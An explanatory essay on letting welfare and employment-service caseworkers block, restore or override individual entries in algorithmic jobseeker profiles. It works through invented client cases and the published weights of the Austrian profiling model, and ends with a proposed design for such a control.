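# Letting caseworkers override or block parts of an algorithmic profile in welfare services

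## Algorithmic profiles in welfare services and the ways staff can intervene

Employment and welfare agencies serve more clients than their staff can see at length, and many use software to sort them. The software computes a score from a client's profile, which is the set of recorded facts and ratings about that client. The score is a number or category, such as the chance of finding work within six months. A caseworker, the frontline official who handles the client, then follows the score or departs from it, as far as the agency allows. The OECD policy brief *Profiling tools for early identification of jobseekers who need extra support* (2018) compares the practice with triage in an emergency room, where staff decide who needs attention now and who can wait. Some agencies let caseworkers reject a score. A less familiar idea is to let them exclude a single entry in the profile, temporarily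 or permanently, so that the software computes the score without it.

### One client's record

Irena, an invented client, is 51. Three years ago she hurt her back and spent eleven months out of work, and a caseworker ticked the health impairment box on her file. She recovered and went back to packing orders in a warehouse. The warehouse has now closed and she has registered as unemployed again, but the box is still ticked.

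Suppose that Irena's agency follows the design that the Austrian employment service commissioned, which outsiders have described in unusual detail. Austria tested it from November 2018, but *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) reported that it was still not in service because of the data protection authority's concerns. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs where the data come from. The agency uses what jobseekers report about themselves, at registration and afterwards, and social security records, which include statements from employers. As far as anyone outside the agency knows, it collects nothing just for the score. The tick on Irena's file dates from a conversation during an earlier spell of unemployment, and the software reuses it.

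The profile has thirteen characteristics, including age, gender, education, occupation, childcare responsibilities, days in employment over the past four years and the type of regional labour market. Another is health impairment, a yes-or-no entry that cannot show the kind of impairment, its severity or the date it ended.

According to Allhutter and colleagues, the software calculates the score by giving each entry in the profile a weight, which statisticians have estimated from the records of past clients, and adding up the weights. If the sum is s, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which lies between 0 and 1. Eppel and colleagues describe a slightly different method, in which the software puts Irena in a small group of past clients who share her combination of characteristics, and her score is the share of that group who found work. In both accounts, the tick places her among people with an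 impairment.

Irena gets two scores: her chance of at least three months of unsubsidised work within the next seven months, and her chance of at least six months of it within the next two years. A client above 66% on the short-term score goes into the high group, a client below 25% on the long-term score goes into the low group, and everyone else goes into the middle group. Suppose, using invented figures, that Irena's short-term score is well under 66% and her long-term score is 24%, but that the long-term score would have been 30% without the tick. How far one entry moves a real score depends on the model's arithmetic. Irena is in the low group by one point, and Allhutter and colleagues criticise the strict cut-offs for this kind of case.

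Irena's group determines what the agency offers her. Under the Austrian plan, the agency reserves in-house counselling, costly training and employment programmes for the middle group, on the theory that they do the most good there, and sends the low group to cheaper outside support. Irena had hoped for a forklift course but will probably not get one.

A pessimistic entry can sometimes help the client. In the Netherlands, according to *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), jobseekers who score below 50 out of 100 get an early interview with a caseworker, while those above 50 start with online services and may wait up to six months for one. If Irena lived there, an outdated health problem in her profile might get her help sooner. Whether she would want the entry removed depends on what the agency does with low scores.

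### Rules, models and judgement

Irena's score came from a statistical model, which is one of three ways of profiling jobseekers that Desiere and colleagues distinguish.

Rule-based profiling sorts clients by fixed criteria such as age or length of unemployment. Until October 2018, the employment service in Flanders aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months of registration and everyone else within twelve. These targets depended only on age, so Irena's back would not have changed hers. The rule followed a political priority rather than the risk of staying unemployed, since a young jobseeker was more likely to find work than a 55-year-old with the same schooling.

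Under caseworker-based profiling, an official makes the judgement, with or without tools. As of 2019, German caseworkers interviewed a new client for about an hour and then classed the client as easy or hard to integrate into the labour market. During the interview, Irena could tell the caseworker that her back is better.

Statistical profiling predicts an outcome, usually long-term unemployment, from the records of earlier clients. Desiere and colleagues say it treats jobseekers as individuals, whereas rules treat them as members of a group. They also explain that such a model assigns each person the average outcome of similar people on file, which describes Irena's case more accurately. Using many inputs makes that group smaller, but her prediction still depends on what happened to other people with the same box ticked.

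Agencies combine the three. The Austrian design moves anyone under 25 with a low score into the middle group by rule, puts anyone who already has a job offer into the high group, and leaves the final decision to the caseworker.

### Scoring, matching and the other uses in welfare

A matching system is software that uses profiles to pair clients with jobs, programmes, homes or carers, whereas a score concerns a single client. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, Körtner and Bonoli (2021) distinguish profiling, which predicts how a jobseeker will fare, from matching, which predicts whether a jobseeker and a vacancy will suit each other. They place targeting, which estimates how much a given programme would help a given client, between the two. The Flemish service's matching tool, JobNet, reportedly uses associations between keywords in jobseekers' profiles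 and keywords in vacancy descriptions. The OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* (2024) reports that half of public employment services use artificial intelligence, most commonly for matching.

The same entry can have quite different effects in the two kinds of system. Irena's tick lowers a percentage in a score, but in a matching system it might remove every vacancy that involves lifting. That would protect her from injury if she has not recovered, but would otherwise exclude her from most of the jobs she knows how to do. An agency that lets staff block an entry therefore has to decide whether the block applies to the score, the matches or both.

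Welfare services other than employment offices use similar software. In child protection screening, staff who take reports about children use a score to help decide which families to investigate. In foster placement, the software matches children with possible carers. Housing agencies score homeless applicants to decide who gets scarce housing first. Benefit agencies compare records to check claims. *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), a policy brief from an EU-funded research project, describes how Estonia's unemployment insurance fund uses automated decisions to set the rate and length of payments.

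The comparison with Irena is limited. When her caseworker ignores a health entry, the risk of being wrong falls mainly on Irena, and the caseworker can ask her about it. A screener who ignores an entry about a parent may be putting a child at risk.

### Five points of intervention

A person can intervene at five points between the record and the service, which the table lists for Irena. The entries in the two right-hand columns depend on how an agency builds its software, and differences between agencies in these columns matter as much as the effect on the score.

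| Act | What changes in her case | What stays on file | What later users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input correction: change a wrong or outdated value and run the algorithm again | The box now reads "no", and she gets a new score | The new value, and the old one if the agency logs changes | The new value, as ordinary fact |
| Input suppression, or blocking: tell the algorithm to ignore a value for this client without deleting it | She gets a new score that takes no account of the health entry | The tick, untouched, and ideally a note of who blocked it, why and until when | The tick; also the block, if the software displays it |
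| Restoration: bring the blocked value back, by hand or when a time limit ends | The health entry counts again | The tick, and the history of the block if the agency keeps it | A normal file, perhaps with that history |
| Output override: depart from the score, group or recommendation | She moves to the middle group; her score is still 24% | Every input and the original score | The low score beside a decision that contradicts it, with a reason if someone wrote one |
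| Declining to use the system | The caseworker decides without a score | The inputs, and possibly no score at all | Often nothing, unless the agency records that nobody consulted the tool |

Corrections are routine. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which combines a questionnaire with existing records, allows them through a "Change of Circumstances" reassessment that either the benefits agency or the contracted employment provider can start. Jobseekers can also decline to answer certain questions, including those on medical conditions and criminal convictions. Declining to answer resembles suppression, except that the client does it and the agency never holds the answer.

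Suppression also differs from leaving a variable out of the model, which removes the input for every client and gives caseworkers no say. Sweden, for example, excludes gender from its profiling models for legal reasons. Suppression, as used here, applies to one client, depends on someone's judgement, and can be undone.

Overrides are the form of control that agencies describe most readily, and the law in some places requires that a human be able to use them. Under the Austrian design, caseworkers can overrule the software and are expected to explain to the client why they did. But an override doesn't correct what caused the wrong score. The agency recalculates the Austrian groups several times a year, and each time the tick on Irena's file will lower her score again. Unless the software carries the override forward, her next caseworker will see the same 24% and have to work out again what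 was wrong with it.

Not every system has an override. In Ireland and the United States, Desiere and colleagues write, the score itself determined when or whether clients got certain services. In Sweden and Denmark, by contrast, caseworkers in 2019 could choose whether to use the tool at all. The Swedish tool was then a separate web application that saved no information, so nobody could later check whether a caseworker had looked at it. Caseworkers can also be required to consult a score but remain free to disagree with it. In Flanders, they had to use the model, but the agency meant it to assist their decisions, not dictate them.

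### Wrong entries and misleading ones

Which of these acts suits Irena depends on what the box means, and the people who tick it may not agree on that.

If the entry means "has a health impairment now", it is false and her caseworker should correct it. Blocking the entry or overriding the score would fix the current score but leave a false statement on file, where the next official or a matching system could still use it.

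Suppose instead that the box means "has had a health impairment in the past four years". Then the entry is true, and unticking it would falsify the record. The honest options are to leave it, block it or override the result. The case for blocking it is that it misleads about Irena. A serious objection is that many past clients with the same tick had also recovered, and the weight the model gives the tick already reflects their careers. Blocking the entry will make her score more accurate only if the caseworker knows something that sets Irena apart from those clients.

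Private information is whatever the caseworker knows about a client that the algorithm's inputs do not contain. A discharge letter from Irena's physiotherapist would qualify. Her return to warehouse work is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model already counts her days in employment. A caseworker who blocks the tick because of those months is partly counting them twice.

There is also a middle case, in which Irena says she is fine and her caseworker believes her, but the doctor's appointment is five weeks away. A correction would be premature, but a block with a time limit would let her apply for the forklift course in the meantime. If the doctor confirms the recovery, the entry can be corrected, provided the box describes her present health. If the doctor does not confirm it, the entry comes back into use, which is probably the most natural case for restoration.

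Even a well-founded block may achieve little if the profile still uses a proxy, an input that carries much of the same information as the blocked one. Irena's employment history still includes the eleven months she spent out of work because of her back. Desiere and colleagues make the same point about laws that keep race out of American models, because education and postal code often correlate strongly with race.

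### Discretion and consistency

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between lawful courses of action in a single case. Agencies want caseworkers to have it because they know their models leave things out. The Austrian service said it could not capture soft skills in data, and it expected caseworkers to weigh those themselves, along with a jobseeker's motivation and social network. A yes-or-no health entry also leaves out a good deal.

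Consistency means that clients in the same relevant situation get the same treatment, whoever handles the case. An agency has a limited number of training places, and if one caseworker gives them out freely while another does not, a client's chances depend on which caseworker she is assigned. This is unfair to clients, hard to defend when one of them complains, and awkward for budget planning. *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists standardising the distribution of funding among the reasons given for the Austrian system.

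Discretion can make an agency more consistent, though people tend to treat the two as opposites and see software as the consistent option. Software gives the same score to the same recorded inputs, but two clients can have the same inputs without being in the same situation. If Irena and a man who still cannot lift a box both have the tick, and their other entries are identical, they both get 24%. If the relevant factor in the definition is present fitness for work, Irena belongs with the healthy clients, and a caseworker who uses her discretion to treat her as one makes the agency more consistent.

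Letting caseworkers override the profile is unfair to some of the other recovered clients. Their caseworkers will never ask about an old injury, won't believe the answer, or will be too rushed to look into it. Those clients keep the tick on their profiles and miss the course, while Irena, whose situation is the same, gets a place.

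## Proposals to let staff block and restore single inputs

Irena's caseworker could get her onto the forklift course by overriding her group. In interviews and design workshops, caseworkers mostly ask for this freedom to decide for themselves, with the software only advising. A request to edit inputs is more specific, because it concerns the data the software calculates from. Sweden's employment service lets staff edit entries and rerun the assessment. Blocking and restoring an entry would need a separate control. Two recent design studies in Germany, one with caseworkers and one with jobseekers, do not propose such a control, though both record complaints that it would partly address.

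*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from the computing research lab GroupLens, quotes a worker who had used the AFST, a tool that scores reports of possible child maltreatment. She dismissed a parent's ten-year-old prison record, which "has nothing to do with what's going on today". An override would leave that entry in place, while a block would let her act on her objection whether or not she was right. She could be wrong, since an old prison record may predict something even when it looks irrelevant to the person reading the file.

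### Flexible matching and advice that does not bind

*Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI* (Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype job recommender for Germany's Federal Employment Agency. For each pairing of a jobseeker and a vacancy, the prototype predicts how likely the employer is to hire the person and how good the match would be, judged by wages and job stability. The team interviewed caseworkers from several parts of the agency, including rehabilitation and the employer service. It asked how they place people now and what they thought of AI, then showed them fictional employment histories, each with the model's five top-ranked jobs.

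The interviewees called the current matching system too strict. It compares employers' requirements with jobseekers' profiles, and it finds few matches when an employer lists many requirements or a profile has few entries. Staff also disliked having to enter so much information for so few suggestions.

In a system this strict, blocking Irena's health entry would restore the vacancies that the entry had removed, but only if the software treated a blocked entry as "no restriction". If it treated the entry as missing from her profile, she could get fewer matches than before.

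The caseworkers wanted jobseekers to understand that the recommendations are not binding and that caseworker and jobseeker will assess each one together. This is a general call for discretion, and they did not ask for control over entries. Such discretion reduces consistency. German caseworkers can decide how intensively they use the system, so its influence on a jobseeker will vary by caseworker.

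The project's plans for explaining recommendations come closer to addressing single inputs. Bauer and colleagues borrow the idea of shared decision-making from medicine. They argue that the jobseeker's position gets weaker if only the caseworker understands why the software suggested a job, so both should receive an explanation they can follow and discuss whether the suggestion makes sense. Irena could then point out that the health entry is out of date. But the plan includes no way for her or the caseworker to remove the entry and see what the software would suggest without it, which seems the obvious next step once they have found that the entry led to the suggestion.

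They also warn that an explanation can omit a sensitive variable, such as gender, that strongly affects the prediction, which makes a biased model look neutral. A screen for blocking entries would have the same fault if it listed only the entries that staff may block. In the figures Bauer and colleagues cite for the Austrian model, being over 50 counts against a jobseeker slightly more (minus 0.7) than a health impairment does (minus 0.67). A caseworker who saw only the health entry might conclude that Irena's back was the main reason for her low score.

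Two survey experiments with German caseworkers tested what makes such systems acceptable to them. *Are case managers willing to entrust counseling tasks to artificial intelligence?* (Dietz, Osiander and colleagues, 2025) examined the role of discretion, client contact and attitudes to technology. According to Bauer and colleagues' summary, whether caseworkers thought they would keep their discretion mattered a great deal to their willingness to use AI, while describing their profession in terms of client contact made no significant difference. Caseworkers who liked AI in general were also more willing to use it in counseling.

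In the other experiment, by the same four researchers, caseworkers compared hypothetical systems for choosing further training. The systems differed in transparency, supplier, time saved and whether their recommendations were binding. This design, called a conjoint experiment, varies several features at once to show how much each one matters to the people choosing. Caseworkers strongly preferred in-house systems with non-binding recommendations, output they could understand and clear time savings.

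A block control fits that list badly in one respect, because the caseworker has to take time to find the entry, give a reason and set a date for each block. If the recommendation is not binding, she can get the same result for the current client by ignoring it. A block mostly benefits whoever uses the file next. Caseworkers might therefore welcome the control in a survey but rarely use it at work, although neither experiment tested this.

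Designers have a practical motive for preserving discretion, because staff abandon tools they distrust. Bauer and colleagues report that caseworkers in Switzerland doubted the accuracy of a statistical system for selecting programmes and refused to use it. The system never got beyond its pilot stage, although it had some positive effects on finding work. The case is a good reason to consult caseworkers early, but it does not show that their doubts were correct. Neither of the survey experiments measured whether caseworkers who keep their discretion make better decisions.

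### What Danish caseworkers would hand over

In *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) describe a workshop they ran with the Danish Association of Social Workers in October 2019. About 35 caseworkers attended, though only nine or ten had worked in a job centre. In groups, they discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old with two children, training in IT, arthritis and early signs of depression, whose status changes from ready for work to not ready. They then voted on whether an algorithm should make, advise on or have no role in each of four decisions.

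| Decision about the client | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Algorithm should do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical documentation | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin an internship with a "soft start" | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether a health evaluation justifies a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The votes concern who decides, and none of the four decisions is about changing the profile. The last row is still relevant to Irena's case, because a third of the voters wanted no algorithm involved when the decision depended on how to read a health evaluation, which is also where a yes-or-no health entry is weakest. However, 21 votes from a mixed group are weak evidence about job centres in general. The researchers did not distinguish between types of AI, so the voters may have had different software in mind.

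Caseworkers at the workshop thought that requesting medical documents was fairly simple, but job-centre staff explained in later interviews why it often is not. Some clients take the request as a breach of trust, so a caseworker may wait. Arthritis is usually easy to document, but a client with a mental health problem may still be undergoing diagnosis and may not know how far the problem explains being out of work. A temporary block would suit such a client, as it would suit Irena while she waits for her doctor's appointment, although the caseworkers did not ask for one.

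The caseworkers also valued AI advice partly as support in negotiations, which weakens the case for blocking. Medical documentation costs the job centre money, and a recommendation from the software would help them persuade a manager to approve it. It could also help them persuade a client to accept an internship. But a caseworker who can block entries before the software makes its recommendation could try different combinations until the result supported her request. The manager would then see the caseworker's own opinion presented as a score. At the least, the manager needs to see the original score next to the new one.

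Flügge and colleagues also stress that doctors, other departments and earlier caseworkers all write parts of a case file, and that caseworkers depend on what those people recorded. Blocking Irena's health entry sets aside a colleague's judgement, and perhaps a doctor's. The colleague may have had a reason that was never recorded, which is an argument for asking them before blocking the entry if they still work there.

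### Who should hold the control

The German and Danish caseworkers imagined using the controls themselves. In a design workshop in Berlin in October 2021, Scott and colleagues found that jobseekers have other priorities. The 13 participants were unemployed migrants aged 27 to 57, most of them with refugee status, and all were attending a training programme that the employment service funded. They worked through a translation of the questionnaire behind the Dutch profiling tool.

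Most participants had no objection to profiling if it helped them find their way in the job market, but they objected to its use to pressure them or refuse them support. One woman complained that her employment office had offered her supermarket jobs although she had a university degree. Another participant expected a low score to be discouraging, while someone else said that criticism would help. Participants wanted a counsellor to see them as whole people, and some doubted that a computer could take account of personality. The workshop was in German, so it left out jobseekers who did not speak the language well enough to take part.

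The researchers conclude that agencies should let both counsellors and jobseekers contest the software's output. They also want explanations written for jobseekers, so that counsellors are not the only ones who understand the system. Their recommendations do not include letting either group change or block an input.

Tuite makes a sharper criticism in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight*, a talk from May 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but largely assigns it to the professional or institution using the system. Tuite argues that oversight then amounts to letting staff override the software, while officials keep the authority to say what the data mean and the unemployed person remains the subject of the decision. A block control that only caseworkers could operate would fit this description. Irena might not learn that someone had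 blocked an entry about her back.

The user research behind the talk supports part of the argument. Focus groups in Denmark, France, Ireland and Slovenia included 17 policymakers, 24 counsellors and 22 unemployed people, and a Slovenian pilot of a labour market information tool involved another 24 unemployed people and 14 caseworkers and counsellors. The caseworkers liked the technology but still thought they should control access to the knowledge. The unemployed people wanted access and autonomy but also wanted to work with a caseworker. So the findings favour shared control over handing control to the client. However, the tool only helped people explore jobs. More is at stake when a tool decides who gets a training place, and clients then have more reason to present themselves favourably.

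Officials may also misjudge what clients want. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about AI in decisions on social benefits. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust even when the researchers paid them for an accurate guess. The surveys compared recipients with the general public. Caseworkers, who meet recipients every day, may guess more accurately, but asking the client is still better than guessing.

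There are good reasons not to give the client sole control. Irena can see that a health entry keeps her off a course, and if courses are scarce she has an incentive to block it even if her back has not healed. Leaving it to clients would also favour those who are confident and speak good German. Participants in the Berlin workshop already found some questions on official websites too complicated to answer. A caseworker can check the facts and explain the consequences, including that removing an unfavourable entry could mean the client gets less help.

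Leaving the client out is worse in employment services than in child protection, because the client bears the consequences and usually knows most about the entry. European data protection law already gives clients a right, in some circumstances, to restrict the use of data about them. In employment services, either the client or the caseworker should be able to propose a block, and both should have to agree to it. In child protection, a parent under investigation has an obvious interest in blocking a prison record, and the child, whose safety is at stake, cannot take part in the decision. A second member of staff should therefore agree to the block instead of the parent.

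### Designs that come close

*Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care* (Highsmith, 2025), a preliminary draft, proposes a way to use caseworkers' knowledge without changing the profile. For each child, the caseworker ranks the available homes, and an algorithm ranks them by predicted welfare, which in the foster care application means how likely the placement is to last. The matching method gives priority to homes that are acceptable on both rankings. One version also avoids leaving a child in a home when another home is higher on both rankings, unless the change would be worse for a second child on both.

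Suppose the caseworker ranks three homes A, B, C and the algorithm ranks them B, A, C. If the child is placed in C, both rankings favour moving the child to A or B. If the child is placed in A, the algorithm favours B but the caseworker does not, so the match can stand. The caseworker influences the match without having to identify which entry in the child's file misled the algorithm. This saves effort but leaves the misleading entry undiscovered.

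In a preliminary simulation, the simplest version of the method raised the share of placements that lasted by 7.8 percentage points compared with letting caseworkers choose in turn. But the simulated caseworkers matched children with foster parents only by race, so the result is weak evidence of what real caseworkers would contribute. Highsmith also proves that no method of this kind can rule out strategic answers. A caseworker can sometimes get a home she prefers by leaving some homes she considers acceptable off her list. If staff have a formal say in a matching system, some will probably learn to answer strategically.

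Some refugee placement software takes a blunter approach and lets staff fix or forbid a match. If a family has relatives in a particular city, an official can send them there whatever the software recommends. This output override is useful because the software can plan everyone else's placement around it. It also shows how the decision affects others, since the family may take a place that the software would have given to someone else. Irena's caseworker could similarly forbid jobs with heavy lifting, which would protect her back without labelling her as impaired in every other calculation.

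Sibyl, an interface for child welfare screening, shows staff how much each input contributes to a score. This would help a screener find a prison record that is pushing a score up, and make a more precise objection than "the number is too high". But a screener could also use it to look for excuses to block inputs that push the score in a direction she dislikes. A large contribution is a reason to check an entry, but many entries contribute a lot because they are true and relevant.

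Other models let people withhold a personal attribute and still get a prediction. These are probably the closest technically to a block, because their designers have to plan for the missing value in advance. The person described usually makes the choice, as with the questions that Australian jobseekers can decline to answer. How free that choice is depends on what happens to people who withhold information. Scott and colleagues report that jobseekers in Poland formally had to consent to profiling, but anyone who refused lost their registration as unemployed and, with it, access to public healthcare.

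### A specification

The table sets out a synthesized design for a block-and-restore control in an employment service. The right-hand column shows which parts rest on a source's findings or recommendations and which are inference.

| Question | Proposed rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which entries can staff block? | Entries about circumstances that can change and that someone can check, such as health, childcare or access to transport. Age, gender and nationality stay outside the control. | Synthesis |
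| Who can block one? | The client or the caseworker proposes it, and both must agree. | Bauer and colleagues recommend joint assessment and Scott and colleagues want both sides able to contest results; the rule on agreement is synthesis |
| How long does it last? | Until a named event, such as a doctor's report, and for three months at most. The entry then returns unless both renew the block. | Synthesis, prompted by the unfinished diagnoses in the Danish interviews |
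| What reason must they give? | One or two sentences on what they know that the profile leaves out, visible to colleagues who use the file. | Synthesis, from the finding of Flügge and colleagues that caseworkers rely on one another's records |
| What does the software show? | The score or matches with and without the entry, and every other input that counted. | Bauer and colleagues call for shared explanations and warn about hidden variables; the paired results are synthesis |
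| Who reviews it? | A colleague outside the case checks a sample of new blocks and every renewal. The client can appeal against a refusal. | Synthesis |

The first rule needs defending because age may harm Irena's score more than her health entry does. Her caseworker can know something about her back that the model does not, but has nothing to add to the fact that she is 51. If it is wrong to count age, it is wrong for every client, so the agency should settle the question as a matter of policy for the whole model. Otherwise one caseworker could count a jobseeker's age and another ignore it. The same goes for gender. Bauer and colleagues think that removing the variable can make job recommendations less useful, and others will disagree.

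The three-month limit is a judgement, and other limits would be reasonable. In Denmark, jobseekers must meet a caseworker at least four times a year, so a three-month block would usually come up at the next meeting. Permanent blocks should be rare. If an entry about Irena will always distort her profile, it is probably either wrong, in which case someone should correct it, or badly defined by the agency. In the few remaining cases, such as a true record of an illness that cannot come back, the reviewing colleague should have to approve the block before it takes effect.

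Review can also deter caseworkers from blocking inputs, because a log of blocks records what caseworkers do. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues report in *Time to Question if We Should* that the Polish profiling system recorded every time a counsellor overruled it, and Scott and colleagues add that some counsellors feared the system was there to watch them. A caseworker who expects trouble for each block will not block Irena's tick. Managers could reduce that fear by reviewing the reasons for blocks and setting no target for their number. They should also look for patterns across cases. If caseworkers across the country keep blocking the same health entry because clients have recovered, the agency should give the entry an expiry date, which would also help clients whose caseworkers never asked whether they had recovered.

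## How blocking an input changes a score or a match

Under the specification, the software should show a client's score with and without the blocked entry, but a score without the entry is hard to define. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the table of results its authors built for the Austrian model, with 81,000 rows, one for each possible combination of entries. The software finds the client's row and reads off her score. Every row has a "yes" or "no" for health impairment, so a client with a blank there has no row. To ignore the field, the software must be told what to use instead, and that choice can decide which group the client ends up in.

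### What can go in the gap

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that explain a model's predictions by removing inputs and measuring what changes. Blocking an input raises the same technical problem of how to produce a prediction without it. Although the paper is not about overrides, five of the solutions it covers would suit a client's profile.

The simplest substitute for a blocked input is a reference value. In a formula that adds up weights, the analyst chooses a reference category for each characteristic and gives it a weight of zero. Deleting a characteristic from the sum therefore has the same effect as putting the client in that category. In the Austrian formula, the reference category for health is "no impairment", so a caseworker who deletes Irena's health, thinking the software will ignore it, causes Irena to be scored as healthy. Deleting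 her age would score her as under 30, and deleting her gender would score her as a man.

The software could instead use the average for all clients. If 20% of them have the tick, it enters 0.2 where the record has 1. Or it could estimate the value from how common the tick is among people whose other inputs match hers.

An agency could instead mark the blocked entry as "missing" and give that marker its own weight. This seems more honest than the other options, but the weight has to come from past clients with blanks, and the agency has none on the day it introduces blocking. The marker could also cause the software to use the wrong model for the client. Holl and colleagues use separate models for people with gaps in their records, typically young people, migrants and people with interrupted careers. At the start of a spell of unemployment, 4% of clients with complete records fell in the low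 range, compared with 29% of clients in Vienna with "fragmented" records. If the software counted a blocked health entry as a gap, it might compare Irena with people whose prospects are much worse than hers.

The last solution is to train a second model without the field and use it for anyone who has the entry blocked. This is clean but takes a lot of work. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, the Austrian system already needed 96 models, because it calculated two scores for four populations at twelve points in a spell of unemployment. If staff could block health, care duties or both, each model would need four versions, for a total of 384 models.

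Covert and colleagues argue that only one way of removing an input is consistent with the standard rules of probability. This method averages the model's predictions over the values the input might have, given everything else known about the case. That supports using an estimate based on the client's other inputs, at least when nobody knows the true value, but a caseworker who blocks an entry often knows something about it.

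### One block, three results

Some of the Austrian system's weights are public, so anyone can work out the effect of a block by hand. Holl and colleagues give an example equation for the short-term score. It starts at 0.10 and subtracts 0.14 for being a woman, 0.70 for being 50 or over, 0.15 for care duties and 0.67 for a health impairment.

Marta, another invented client, is 54, has a child at school and has the health tick. In every other respect she matches the starting point: she has only compulsory schooling, Austrian citizenship, a service job, a home in a district with a good labour market, and four years of steady work with no earlier claims. Her sum is

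0.10 − 0.14 − 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.67 = −1.56

and her score is 1/(1 + e^1.56), or 17.4%.

The weights act on the odds of finding work, so the same weight changes the percentage by different amounts for different clients. The tick multiplies anyone's odds by e^(−0.67), or about a half. It lowers Marta's chance by about 12 percentage points, from 29.1% to about 17%. It would lower the chance of a young man at the starting point by about 16 points, from 52% to 36%.

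| What the software uses for health | Sum | Marta's score | Against a 25% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", as recorded | −1.56 | 17.4% | Below |
| Reference value, "no" | −0.89 | 29.1% | Above |
| Average for all clients, 20% impaired | −1.02 | 26.4% | Above |
| Estimate from her other inputs, 60% likely | −1.29 | 21.6% | Below |

The weights are real, but the 20%, the 60% and the single cut-off line are invented. In the actual design, the 25% cut-off applies to the two-year score, which has its own weights. The figures would also differ in a model where entries interact, for example one in which an impairment counts for more after age 50.

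With these numbers, the same block moves Marta up a group under two of the replacements and leaves her in the same group under the third. Entering 0.6 treats her as having six-tenths of an impairment, which no one can have. The software could instead calculate both of her possible scores and average them in the proportion 60 to 40, which gives 22.1%. This is equivalent to merging the two rows of the big table that differ only in the tick. The two methods usually agree about the group, but if the estimate fell between 31% and 35%, they would put her in different groups.

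The right replacement depends on why the caseworker blocked the entry. If she has a letter in which a doctor declares Marta fit, the 60% estimate is perverse, because it puts back most of an impairment that the doctor has ruled out. "No" is the better value, although it assumes that people who have recovered do as well as people who were never ill. Nobody can test that assumption with the Austrian records, because the entry has no end date. If the caseworker only doubts the entry, because it is old and the medical appointment is weeks away, "no" is too strong, and the estimate is the fair replacement even though it leaves Marta in the low group.

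A block control therefore needs two settings, one for "this no longer applies" and one for "we don't know", and the caseworker's written reason should support the one she picks. This gives a busy caseworker one more decision and tempts her to pick whichever setting gives the result she wants. An agency might accept some choices made this way. The Austrian service told an equality body that it had set its cut-offs so that errors would tend to fall in the middle group, where clients keep full support. By the same reasoning, it could use "no" in doubtful cases if it had enough places for everyone who moved up.

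### How proxies undo a block

Blocking the tick removes the weight of the tick and nothing else. Irena has no care duties, but she does have an earlier claim. In the specimen equation, a claim in one of the past four years adds 0.65, perhaps because seasonal workers sign on regularly and go back to work quickly. A claim of 180 days or more takes off 0.80. If Irena matches the starting point in everything else, her sum is

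0.10 − 0.14 − 0.70 − 0.67 + 0.65 − 0.80 = −1.56

which happens to be the same as Marta's. Changing the health entry to "no" raises her to 29.1%, but the long claim still takes off its 0.80, and she had that claim because of her back. Someone who had been out of work for eighteen months would also fall short of the model's standard for steady employment. That takes off another 0.74, which is more than the tick does.

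Irena's caseworker might also want to block the length of the claim, since it has the same cause. Irena would then keep the bonus for having had a claim but lose the penalty for its length, and her score would rise to 47.8%. Blocking every entry about the claim along with the tick gives 32.3%. Entries that describe the same event therefore have to be blocked together. Blocking only the number of claims could also create an impossible profile, in which a client has no earlier claims but had a long one.

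The statistically better replacements give proxies more influence. The 60% estimate of Marta's health would come from proxies, the other entries that tend to go with ill health. A second model trained without the health entry would penalize long claims and patchy employment more heavily, because they would now also reflect part of the effect of illness. This is reasonable if the caseworker objects that the entry is unreliable, but the block has mostly failed if she thinks it wrong to count Irena's old injury against her at all.

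Blocking citizenship may do little to change a score. In the example equation, coming from outside the European Union subtracts only 0.05, while living in a district with a weak labour market can subtract 0.83. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* warns that the district can become a proxy for the disadvantages of ethnic minorities who live there. The service also used a separate model to score people with a "migration background", and blocking citizenship would not necessarily remove them from it.

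An agency can find out how much blocking an entry will achieve by training a model to predict that entry from the rest of the profile. If the model predicts the entry well, the block will do little, and the screen should warn the caseworker before she spends time on it. But if the entry concerns health, the agency will have built a tool for guessing clients' health, which would work just as well on clients who had refused to disclose it.

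### Filters

A matching system that filters either lists a vacancy or excludes it, so it has no weights to adjust, and replacing a blocked input with a population average doesn't help. Suppose 100 vacancies are within reach of Irena's home, and her recorded back injury excludes 60 because they involve lifting. Blocking the injury record brings back all 60, unless the system, like the German one, counts a blank as a failure to meet the requirement.

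If her back has not healed, more than half of her list now consists of jobs that could injure her again. A filter that lets through the wrong job can put someone in hospital, which is worse than the wasted training place that might result from a score a few points too high. The injury might also be on file twice. If an old "light work only" note also excludes 50 of the same 60 vacancies, blocking the injury brings back only ten.

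Showing the 60 vacancies with a warning that each involves lifting would be safer, because Irena and her caseworker could judge them one at a time. But someone would have to read 60 advertisements, many of which don't say how heavy the loads are. A more precise entry, such as "No lifting above 15 kilograms", would help more than a block because it would exclude only the jobs that are beyond her. However, entering it would be a correction rather than a block, and would require a medical opinion and employers who state the weights.

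### Who loses the place

If the forklift course has twenty seats and the agency fills them from the middle group, Irena's better score gets her a seat that would have gone to someone else. Austria planned for this situation. The service had a stagnating budget and a growing number of jobseekers, and it wanted the model to help it ration.

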